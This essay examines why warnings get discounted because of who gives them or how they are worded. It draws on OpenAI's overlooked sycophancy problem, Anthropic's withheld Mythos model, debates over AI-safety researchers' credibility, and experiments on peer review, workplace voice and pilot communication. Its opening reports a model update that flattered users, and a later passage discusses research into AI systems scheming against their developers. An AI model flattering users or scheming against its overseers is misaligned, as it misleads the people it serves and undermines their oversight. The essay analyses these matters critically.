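In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that, before it released a model update, some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who had tried the update also seemed to like it. Managers had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few people's impressions. They released it,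 and OpenAI later called that the wrong decision.

The testers were in the same position as Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, when he knew that cold was bad for the seals but could not say how bad. In both cases the people in charge had to weigh numbers against an expert's unease. OpenAI's numbers were also poor evidence of whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering, because people enjoy flattery and a trial of what they liked would have gone well either way. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the update, and it thought this had helped cause the problem.

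OpenAI overrode the warning mostly because of the kind of evidence behind it, not because of who gave it. It had asked these people to test the model because of their expertise. A senior executive with the same hunch might have been taken more seriously, but OpenAI's account includes no such case for comparison. The account also comes from the company that made the mistake, which may find it easier to admit that it trusted metrics too much than that it rushed. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if it cannot measure them precisely.

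### Claude Mythos Preview

The GPT-4o testers warned their own company, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned the public about its own product in April 2026. It decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

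Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was marketing, since a company that calls its model too good at hacking to release is also telling customers how good the model is. Most outsiders could not try Mythos themselves, so they had to rely largely on Anthropic's word and whatever evidence it published.

The research group Epoch AI confirmed part of Anthropic's warning about Mythos when it reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which means turning known weaknesses into working attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch found it unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws, so that part of the warning remains unproven.

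On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The release is consistent with two interpretations. A sceptic could say that Anthropic decided the danger was tolerable as soon as it had a product to sell. Anthropic's defenders could answer that the delay had given organisations time to fix their software and the company time to build the safeguards.

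The evidence that people discounted this warning because of its source is mixed. Some critics suspected it was advertising, which they would not have suspected if a university laboratory had announced the same results. But some of the doubt arose because outsiders could not check the evidence, and any source that withheld the model would have faced it. Whether it is reasonable to distrust an interested source is a separate question, discussed later.

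### "Doomers" and "cults"

Epoch could compare Mythos with earlier models, but nobody can yet run a similar check on the claim that AI might one day escape human control and kill everyone. People who take that possibility seriously are often called doomers or cult members. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics thought AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI act in accordance with human values, was "very fringe". In the same article, the researcher Naomi Saphra compares academics' attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion.

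Such remarks used to be harsher. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute, published a poll in which most of the AI experts who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. He also quoted an anonymous expert who compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a book on its dangers, to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni apologised for the comparison but maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk on data. That is fair, but a poll about when superintelligence will arrive doesn't measure how dangerous it would be.

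People who use these labels often have serious criticisms too. Transformer's article describes a small community whose members share offices, friends, funders and sometimes homes. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers skip peer review and post their findings on the internet forum LessWrong. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

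In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) made a related criticism of research into whether AI systems scheme against their developers. They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers who badly wanted a result read too much into what the animals did. A small, overlapping group of researchers had written most of the scheming papers, and most of them already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments.

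An objection to weak controls or loose definitions applies to a paper no matter who wrote it. The objection about overlapping authors does concern the source, but it is relevant to the evidence because ten researchers who share a teacher, a funder and a set of assumptions may all make the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten unconnected researchers.

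In safety researchers' defence, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Computer science reviewers are also overworked, and some have handed their reviewing to chatbots. But the criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility from outsiders, because Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, and in an earlier survey of 17 prominent safety experts about what their community was getting wrong, the main complaints were that it was insular and its arguments were too theoretical.

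### The reputation trap

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) describes a "reputation trap", in which a subject becomes so disreputable that any scientist who looks at it with an open mind loses standing too. Respectable people therefore stay away, and those who remain cannot repair the subject's reputation by argument because nobody reputable will listen. Price thinks that labels such as "crank" and "pseudoscience" can do more damage than hurting people's feelings. He calls them epistemic slurs because people use them to express contempt as well as to say that a claim lacks evidence.

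Price had tried to do something about this. In 2012 he told the astronomer Martin Rees that people found some of the catastrophic risks the two of them wanted to study "a bit flakey". They and the investor Jaan Tallinn then set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, partly so that Cambridge's reputation would make such work respectable. That kind of support can get people to listen to a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is correct.

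Price's main example of a reputation trap is cold fusion, the claim, first made in 1989, that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature. The example is awkward because cold fusion has so far not been vindicated as handwashing in Vienna was, and looks more like the radon earthquake predictions at L'Aquila. Price bet a friend a dinner on one inventor's reactor, and by 2015 he thought that fraud or a persistent measuring error was becoming an unlikely explanation for its results. Google spent $10 million looking for the 1989 effect and did not find it. In 2021 a US government research agency said that there was still no widely accepted experiment that others could repeat on demand. Price admits that progress has been slower than he hoped, but he still expects the field to become respectable.

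He thinks critics of cold fusion were at fault whether or not it is real, because they did not consider the consequences of being wrong. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) applied the same reasoning to AI after the journal *Nature* ran an editorial dismissing "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. They argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. They also wrote that anyone who catches themselves disrespecting a messenger because they dislike the message should treat that as a danger sign.

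A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of checking. Price (2023) concludes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people who want to dismiss such a risk, even experts, have a much heavier burden of proof than those who raise it.

Anyone can make a warning seem important by multiplying a small probability by eight billion people. If the size of the claimed disaster were enough to earn a warning a hearing, there would be too many warnings to hear. Price's rule is a good reason to investigate a warning backed by some evidence or a plausible mechanism, but it can't be used to estimate how probable the disaster is or to decide what to do about it. Price and Connelly also concede that Boisjoly and his colleagues had a much closer connection to the danger, because they had worked on the system they warned about.

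Worries about extinction may also no longer be caught in a reputation trap. Price and Connelly themselves noted that the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street, and that many of the field's leading scientists shared the concern. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

### Regulatory capture and the employees' letter

As AI safety has become more respectable, critics have turned from calling its advocates eccentric to questioning their interests. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for laws requiring the leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on site. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.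 He opposed a general pause.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". This means an industry gaining control over its own regulation, for instance when large companies obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This is a serious objection to a proposed law. Expensive tests could protect Anthropic from new competitors, and outside evaluators could grow too close to the companies they inspect. A critic could make that case by examining whom each part of the plan would burden, though some parts, such as the waiting period, would restrict Anthropic itself.

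But a law can favour the company that proposes it and still deal with a real danger. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead other AI companies, had supported an earlier call from Amodei for a slowdown. They may have feared the same danger or seen the same commercial advantage.

Critics have accused safety advocates of serving opposite interests. Nature's editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed public campaigns about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". A former Biden official quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* said that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists (members of a charitable movement that funds much AI safety work) as nearly as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while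 people on the left in Washington think they are the devil. These critics are probably right about some of the people they have in mind, but the same campaign can hardly be intended both to help the industry and to harm it.

Some of the community's own members understand why people are suspicious. Daniel Filan, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

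Employees are in a slightly different position from their chief executives. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They had credibility as insiders, and a slowdown could cost them money if it reduced the value of their shares. But many of them would keep well-paid jobs working on the technology they were warning about, and a critic could suspect them of wanting rules that protected their employers. Their signatures show that the worry is common inside the industry, but not how common, because people chose whether to sign. The number of signatures also cannot show whether automated AI development will get out of control.

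Companies may also make it harder for employees to give warnings than to make promises. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, OpenAI resembled NASA before the loss of Columbia, when managers asked for proof from the worried engineers but not from the expert who reassured them. But this is one person's account, and companies have reasons to check what their staff publish other than hiding danger.

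### Present harms and extinction

Researchers who study the harm AI does now and those who worry about extinction have also discounted one another. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about the risks of digital intelligence. When CNN asked him about Gebru and other whistleblowers, he said her concerns were not as "existential" as his. A coalition of campaigners replied in an open letter published by Free Press, a media advocacy group. They rejected "the premise that only wealthy white men get to decide" what counts as an existential threat, and said technology had always posed such a threat to marginalised people.

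The coalition was right that Hinton and Gebru received very different treatment. Journalists called Hinton the godfather of AI and politicians asked to meet him, while much of the coverage of Gebru concerned whether she had resigned. Both were prominent Google researchers who left and warned about AI, but they gave different warnings, Hinton left on good terms, and millions of people had started using ChatGPT by the time he left. Comparing their reception therefore cannot show how much race or sex mattered.

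Hinton compared the size of two dangers, so his claim was about the warnings, although he could have disagreed with Gebru without ranking her concerns below his. The coalition's reply was partly about who was speaking. Gebru and Émile Torres took this further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which traces the ambition to build human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. If they are right about the history, it may explain whose interests the field neglects, but it does not show whether an advanced AI system would be safe.

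The case for putting present harms first does not depend on anyone's identity. Biased software and exploited workers already exist, whereas nobody has observed an AI system threatening humanity's survival. Attention and money are limited, and a company facing rules on its current products might prefer to discuss hypothetical products. Nature's editors also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion, which could leave out people with direct experience of the harm.

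Price replies that governments need to deal with both, because decisions about AI now will limit their choices later. Some safety advocates have been slow to accept this because they worried that campaigning about jobs or surveillance would push extinction off the agenda. The commentator Anton Leicht still fears that a broad popular movement would eventually drop extinction. But Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which the public ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI, and suggests that safety advocates may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all.

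Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, they showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured the worries of ordinary readers, who can worry about both at once. The result may not apply to a legislator with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget, because they have to choose which to address.

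## Does rank or group membership change the hearing a warning gets?

Hoes and Gilardi could measure how headlines about AI catastrophe affected readers because they decided who saw the headlines. Other researchers have tested the effect of the speaker in the same way. They attribute the same message to different people and randomly assign each participant one version.

Historical cases rarely show how much the speaker alone affects listeners' responses. In Flint, for example, the evidence changed along with the speaker. Experiments can isolate the speaker's effect by giving listeners the same warning from randomly assigned speakers. The groups of listeners should then be alike on average, so if their responses differ by more than chance would explain, the speaker must be the reason. The size of the gap measures the source discount between those two speakers, but only on average. If 60 per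 cent of listeners reject a warning from a junior and 40 per cent reject it from a senior, rank affects the overall response, but researchers can't tell which listeners it swayed.

### One manuscript under different names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes a peer-review experiment using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Both helped run the experiment. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. For the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Reviewers who accepted it received the same manuscript with Inoua's name, Smith's name or no name on it, and returned 313 reports.

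| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The source discount between the novice, Inoua, and the laureate, Smith, is about 43 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of the rejections under Inoua's name would not have occurred under Smith's. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 points, while Inoua's raised it by 17.

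The names also changed what reviewers thought of the evidence. About a fifth of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the paper's conclusions, compared with roughly three in five of those who saw Smith's. The reviewers were specialists who had the whole argument to read, and they had nothing to gain by flattering Smith, because he would not learn who wrote the reports.

In some of the results, the newcomer, Inoua, was at less of a disadvantage. The editor sent other researchers invitations that named Inoua, Smith or nobody as the author. Of those who replied, 29 per cent accepted when the invitation named Inoua, 31 per cent when it named nobody and 39 per cent when it named Smith. The difference between the first two figures is small enough to be chance. People who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's also judged it less harshly, and his remaining disadvantage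 compared with fully anonymous review was too small to distinguish from chance. But a manager who gets an alarming memo has usually not volunteered to read it, so the less favourable figures in the table may be a better guide to how warnings are received.

The experiment used one paper and one pair of authors. Their names may also have suggested different ethnic backgrounds to reviewers, so fame may not account for the whole gap. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* gives some support from a much larger set of papers, comparing 21,535 articles from 71 leading computer science conferences, some of which let reviewers see authors' names. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the articles where reviewers could see names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. However, nobody assigned the policy at random, so conferences that hide names may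 differ in other ways.

### Credit for speaking up

Howell, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Who Gets Credit for Input?*, studied voice, the research term for raising concerns or suggestions with someone able to act on them. They asked 693 employees in 89 units of credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers, how often they spoke up, and asked supervisors how much they noticed and valued it. Among employees who reported speaking up equally often, supervisors gave more credit to those who belonged to the ethnic majority, worked full time or were central to the office's informal networks. Some lower-status groups spoke up more than others, but this did not make up for the credit they lost.

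According to The FINANCIAL's *Your Boss Probably Can't Hear You When You Speak*, supervisors rated input from white employees half a point more valuable than input from non-white employees. Employees with more than a year in the job had the same advantage over new hires. The effects carried over into performance ratings a year later. Among employees who spoke up, an experienced, full-time white woman could expect a rating 10 per cent higher than a newly hired, part-time black man. Women did better than men in these offices, partly because most of the staff were women.

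Because this was a field study, it did not control what employees said. Two people can speak up equally often and say very different things, and someone in their first month may have less useful suggestions than someone who knows the business. That could plausibly explain why supervisors would prefer experienced staff, but it doesn't explain the gap between white and non-white employees well unless the two groups differed in some way that the researchers did not measure.

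In an experiment for *The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018), Elizabeth McClean and colleagues had participants listen to a meeting of a fictional insurance sales team in which either "Eric" or "Erica" spoke from the same script. Listeners were more inclined to see Eric as a leader when he proposed new ideas, but Erica gained nothing from proposing the same ideas. When the speaker instead pointed out problems with what the team was doing, listeners were no more inclined to see either Eric or Erica as a leader.

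A safety warning is much closer to pointing out a problem than to proposing an idea. The experiment is therefore good evidence that men get more credit for suggestions, but not that they get more for warnings. It also measured how speaking up affected the speaker, not whether the team followed the advice. A team can take a woman's advice without giving her credit, which is unfair to her but does not put anyone in danger.

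Older findings that men have more influence than women in groups may also be going out of date. *The Most Influential Person in the Room*, a conference paper from August 2026, cites recent evidence that people now see women and men as equally competent. It also notes that few experiments have directly tested the effect of social class, although researchers routinely list class alongside sex as a source of status. This gap makes it harder to understand how a landlord treated the tenants of Grenfell Tower.

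### Criticism from outsiders

People discount speakers for their cultural position as well as their rank. The best-known experiments on this come from the Australian psychologist Matthew Hornsey. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002), Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson had Australians read negative comments about Australians, attributed either to another Australian or to a foreigner. Participants reacted more defensively when they thought the critic was foreign. Hornsey calls this stronger reaction to outsiders' criticism the intergroup sensitivity effect. According to the University of Queensland (2004), where he worked, similar research on Queenslanders, Muslims and university students also found it.

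In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) ran three experiments to find out whether people resist foreigners' criticism of their country because they doubt the foreigners' knowledge or because they are loyal to their group. Hornsey told the university that a foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met just as much defensiveness as one who had never been there. People seemed to doubt the outsider's motives more than their knowledge.

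If so, standing and cultural position are separate problems for someone giving a warning, and more experience helps only with standing. Stockton Rush, for example, suspected the motives of other submersible builders, and more proof of their expertise would not have removed that suspicion.

The insider's advantage has limits. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for a member to criticise the group in front of outsiders. An employee who takes a concern to a newspaper may therefore lose some of the goodwill that an insider would otherwise have. The outsider's disadvantage can also shrink. In one experiment by another team, the gap between insiders and outsiders appeared when the critic spoke in private and vanished when the critic was clearly addressing a large public audience. (The wording of the criticism matters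 too, and experiments on that come later.)

The strength of the effect is also in some doubt. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, point out that most of the classic studies were underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to detect the effect reliably. Small studies tend to overestimate effects because only a large difference stands out from the noise in a small sample, and journals prefer to publish differences that stand out.

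Thürmer and McCrea also note that bystanders who belong to neither group think it inappropriate for one group to criticise another. Loyalty can't explain that, because they have no group to defend. *Rules of engagement* reports a similar result from three experiments on public statements about the refugee crisis. Participants preferred internal critics so consistently that they rated members of their own group lower for criticising a different group. They apparently followed a general rule that people should criticise their own group rather than other groups.

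Participants in those experiments also thought internal critics were more constructive and more expert. This is hard to reconcile with Hornsey's finding that real experience did not help a foreigner. Perhaps people first decide whether a critic has the right to speak and then judge the critic's expertise to fit that decision, but the experiments do not show which judgment comes first.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to technical warnings. Unlike telling Australians what is wrong with Australians, telling a water department that its pipes are leaching lead need not insult anyone. The experiments probably apply best when accepting a warning means accepting blame, as it did for the doctors Semmelweis warned.

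### Disliking the person who brings bad news

People can also dislike a messenger who has criticised nobody. In *Shooting the Messenger* (2019), John, Blunden and Liu report eleven experiments on this. In the first, as the British Psychological Society describes it, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant would win an extra $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. The colleague had no influence over the draw, but participants who lost found the colleague less likeable than those who won did.

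The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected. It went together with a false belief that the messenger had meant harm. It weakened when the researchers told participants that the messenger wished them well. As with Hornsey's foreigners, the listener's guess about the messenger's motive seems to matter a good deal.

The news caused the dislike and would have done so whoever read out the number. Nobody doubted the result of the draw either, so this is not itself source discount. But the dislike could lead to a discount later. If an engineer brings a manager bad news in March, the manager may want to avoid that engineer in June, and a June warning from the engineer would then get a worse hearing than the same warning from a colleague. The experiments did not follow participants long enough to test this.

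Research on computing projects comes closer to measuring a decision. Cuellar notes in *Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* that projects that fail usually show plenty of warning signs first, and that often at least one team member tries to point them out. Cuellar and his colleagues call it the deaf effect when a decision maker ignores or overrules such a report and continues the project.

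In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) had participants play a decision maker who receives bad news about a project. Those who thought the report was relevant were willing to cut back, but their view of its relevance depended heavily on the reporter's credibility and sex.

*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which people tended to ignore bad news from someone whose role did not include reporting it, or whom they did not find credible. The reporter's role and credibility affected how relevant the news seemed and how risky the project looked, and those judgements affected the decision. Men saw less risk than women and were more likely to ignore the report.

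The finding about credibility is unsurprising and may reflect quite reasonable judgment, because a report from an unreliable person is weaker evidence. The finding about roles is more useful because a person's job is a weaker guide than their credibility to whether a project is failing, although an auditor has probably examined more of the project than a worried colleague has. The finding about roles also fits Flint and Columbia, where officials questioned whether it was the speaker's place to raise the matter.

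*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) lists other conditions that make decision makers more likely to ignore bad news, which is known as the deaf effect. They do so more often when they see little risk of failure, overestimate their control over events, or think the organisation is highly political. None of these conditions depends on who reports the news, so a manager who feels in control will ignore a credible reporter too, though perhaps a little less often.

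### Listeners who have power

The listener's rank may matter as much as the speaker's. In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012), Tost, Gino and Larrick tested how feeling powerful affects people's use of advice. In the first of four experiments, 107 students guessed the weights of three people from photographs. They then wrote four or five sentences about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or a trip to the supermarket. Then they guessed the weights again after seeing another person's estimates, which were all within 5 per cent of the truth. They earned a dollar for each guess within ten pounds of the true weight.

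The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A student who first guessed 150 pounds, saw an estimate of 170 and changed the guess to 160 would score 0.5. A score of 0 means the student ignored the advice. Students who had written about having power ignored the advice on 66 per cent of their guesses, compared with 34 per cent for the supermarket group and 26 per cent for those who had written about being in someone else's power.

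The third experiment, with 199 students, also varied the adviser. Some participants learned that their adviser had performed in the top 5 per cent in an earlier session, and others that the adviser had been average. The table shows how often they ignored the advice completely.

| What the participant had written about | Average adviser | Expert adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Being in someone else's power | 31% | 7% |
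| Having power over someone | 53% | 56% |

Participants who had been thinking about their own weakness paid attention to who was advising them, while those who had been thinking about their own power ignored experts about as often as they ignored average performers. Replacing an average adviser with an expert would have made almost no difference to the second group, so they showed almost no source discount under the counterfactual test.

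When a powerful person dismisses a warning from someone junior, the junior person may reasonably feel slighted, but the same listener might have dismissed an expert too. Rush rejected both insiders and outsiders, which looks more like the bottom row of the table than like prejudice against any one of them.

Tost and colleagues think that powerful people treat an expert's advice as a challenge. High-power participants with an expert adviser felt more competitive than low-power participants, scoring 5.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale. In the fourth experiment, the researchers made powerful participants feel cooperative towards their advisers, who then received more weight for their advice if they were experts than if they were novices.

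There are two reasons to be careful with these results. In the second experiment, 132 students guessed the value of coins in a jar, and the average weight of advice was 0.63 in the low-power group and 0.14 in the high-power group. That is a remarkably large difference to get from a few sentences of writing. The same experiment also tested whether power changed the response to the adviser's experience, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in eighteen, and the convention is one in twenty.

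The paper's second author, Francesca Gino, is another reason for caution. Harvard found that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies wrongdoing. The findings have made researchers want to know who handled the data in all her work. A project called Many Co-Authors invited all 143 of her co-authors to say where their data came from, and it publishes their answers without vetting them. The basic link between power and ignoring advice does not depend on her work, because a different team found it in four studies, including a survey in which coworkers rated how well professionals took advice. The more specific claim that powerful people ignore experts and novices equally has less support.

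### Real reports and real decisions

Participants in these experiments risked little. A student who ignored good advice lost a dollar or two, and a participant who kept a fictional project going lost nothing. With lives at stake, a decision maker might look harder at the evidence and care less about who supplied it. But high stakes can also bring deadlines, sunk costs and fear of blame, which might make an unwelcome speaker easier to dismiss. The experiments can't show which tendency is stronger.

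In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed more than two million reports made through the internal reporting systems of publicly traded American companies. Managers were more likely both to believe and to act on secondhand reports than reports from people who had seen something happen themselves, although common sense suggests they should do the opposite. The researchers then ran experiments to find out why.

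The result suggests that guesses about which speakers managers will discount can be wrong, but it concerns how speakers came to know something, not their rank or group. The reports also differed in content. Employees may pass on a colleague's story only when it is serious or well documented, and such stories would deserve more action.

The study with real reports did not hold their content fixed. The experiments that did so used no real safety warnings, and most of them did not measure whether people acted. John and colleagues measured how likeable the messenger was, Hornsey and colleagues measured defensiveness, and McClean and colleagues measured who seemed like a leader. Those responses may not match what people do. Jackie Stewart was unpopular, for example, but the drivers still got many of the barriers they asked for.

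The peer-review experiment comes closest to combining the two, because expert reviewers made a real recommendation about a real paper. A company could run a similar test by sending the same safety report to several qualified assessors, varying the job title at the top, and recording whether each ordered an inspection.

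## Does tone change whether a warning is acted on?

Researchers test the effect of rank by giving listeners the same words from different speakers, and the effect of tone by keeping the speaker and changing the words. Tone is harder to isolate because a gentler wording often leaves out part of the message. Two equally worried passengers might say "We should turn back" and "Is the weather getting worse?", but only the first has proposed turning back.

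A blunt warning may offend, and a soft one may not register as a warning. Fischer explains in *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*, a report to NASA on airline pilots, that this problem is worse for juniors, because a captain may take a direct order from a subordinate as a threat and refuse to comply, but may also mistake a polite hint for indecision.

### Polite and abrupt challenges in a hospital

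In *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, Barlow, Watson and colleagues (2023) asked 208 clinicians at an Australian hospital to imagine that a colleague had caught them breaking an infection-control rule. In one story they were standing in an infectious patient's room without protective equipment, and in the other they had apparently moved between two patients without cleaning their hands. The researchers varied the colleague's profession, seniority and manner, and each participant read one polite challenge and one abrupt one. The table shows how acceptable participants found the colleague's behaviour on a 1 to 7 scale.

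| Listeners | Polite challenge | Abrupt challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses and midwives (142) | 5.02 | 3.18 |
| Allied health staff, such as physiotherapists (44) | 5.67 | 3.54 |
| Doctors (22) | 4.72 | 3.94 |

The difference among doctors was not statistically significant, and the researchers suggest that doctors may prefer short, sharp messages. But the researchers had wanted at least 50 doctors and got 22, too few to distinguish a modest preference from none. The doctors also said the abrupt challenge made them more uncomfortable.

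Abruptness may hurt juniors more than seniors. The doctors expected to answer an abrupt junior less respectfully than a polite one (4.47 against 6.17), while a senior's manner made no clear difference. If a larger study confirmed this, some of what people call a problem of tone would be source discount, because people would take the same sharp words better from someone senior.

The participants were predicting their reactions, and someone who resents a rebuke may still wash their hands. The two kinds of challenge also differed in content as well as tone. In Barlow and colleagues' printed examples, the abrupt speaker orders the listener out of the room, while the polite one describes what the listener did, explains that washing protects patients, and asks what happened. Participants may have liked the explanation more than the courtesy.

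Politeness confused some clinicians in a related study, *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* (Barlow, Morse and colleagues, 2023). The study put 138 clinicians through 22 simulated ward rounds in which someone playing a junior nurse was worried that a patient who had fallen at home was about to go back there without support. She was polite and wordy in half the rounds and abrupt in the other half, but always hinted at the problem instead of saying that the patient should stay. Afterwards, some people who had heard the polite version said it was clear and made them feel respected. Others had been confused because they expected a safety warning to be confrontational. The researchers suspect that politeness made the problem seem less serious to them.

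The abrupt version was not much clearer. The nurse ended it by telling the team that she just needed them to do something, without saying what. A speaker can be exact while staying polite, so being understood does not necessarily require being blunt.

### Disagreement, anger and activism

Some listeners will resent even a polite warning because it asks them to change course. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenge a policy or practice with employees who defend one. In 281 restaurants, managers gave the challengers poorer performance ratings. In an experiment, 45 business students and professionals judged challengers to be less loyal and more threatening, and were less willing to accept their ideas. In a third study, described by the Institute for Public Relations, 51 teams of undergraduates ran an imaginary chain of bookshops, and challengers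 also got less support for their suggestions.

In these studies, a message is "challenging" because of what the speaker wants, however gently they ask. Most safety warnings are challenging in this sense, so politeness can reduce the penalty but probably not remove it. The penalty would fall on anyone with the same message, so it is not source discount. A good relationship may not help much. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that leaders were no more receptive to challenging messages from employees they felt close to.

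Listeners also interpret the same tone differently depending on who uses it. In *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?*, Brescoll and Uhlmann (2008) showed people videos of men and women at work who expressed anger, sadness or no emotion. Viewers gave angry men more status than sad men, but gave angry women less status than angry men, whether the woman was a trainee or a chief executive. They tended to attribute a woman's anger to her character and a man's to his circumstances. When Brescoll and Uhlmann supplied an outside reason for the anger, the gap between the sexes disappeared. An engineer who is angry about a leaking valve might therefore benefit from mentioning the valve first.

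Their last experiment divided 133 people among six videos, about 22 for each. Participants rated status, salary and competence, not whether a warning deserved action. A large group that includes Uhlmann has since revisited the question in Tierney, Cyrus-Lai and colleagues' *Who respects an angry woman?* (2025), so relying on the 2008 result alone would be unwise.

Campaigners can put listeners off before saying anything. *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues, 2013) found that negative stereotypes of environmentalists and feminists made people less willing to do what these activists recommended. In a passage quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*, the researchers report that a "typical" environmentalist motivated people less than an "atypical" one or an advocate whose type was not specified. This comparison is close to the counterfactual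 test, and the source discount it shows comes from cultural position. But the participants were deciding about their own habits, which is very different from a manager deciding whether to shut down a plant.

In three experiments, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements* found that such tactics made people identify less with a movement and support it less, although they are effective for gaining publicity. Whether forceful campaigning is worth the lost support depends on how much the speaker needs publicity. A tenant whose landlord ignores her letters may need it badly, but an engineer who is already on the phone to the launch manager doesn't need it.

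Forceful campaigners can also help their more moderate allies, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. If warnings work the same way, a person who shouts may be ignored but still help a calmer colleague get a hearing for the same concern.

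### How pilots correct one another

Aviation researchers have worried more about warnings that are too soft. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 American airline pilots short descriptions of a colleague's mistakes and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In one, the other pilot was flying towards a thunderstorm 25 miles ahead. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers, who rank below captains, mostly hinted, with remarks such as "That return [weather radar echo] at 25 miles looks mean."

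Captains and first officers both became more direct when the danger was greater. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests, and statements of the form "we need to" rose from 4 to 16 per cent of first officers' requests. But first officers still hinted more often than they used any other form. Women phrased their corrections much as men of the same rank did. Pilots from three European countries also followed the pattern, though the gap between ranks was smaller, and in one group first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

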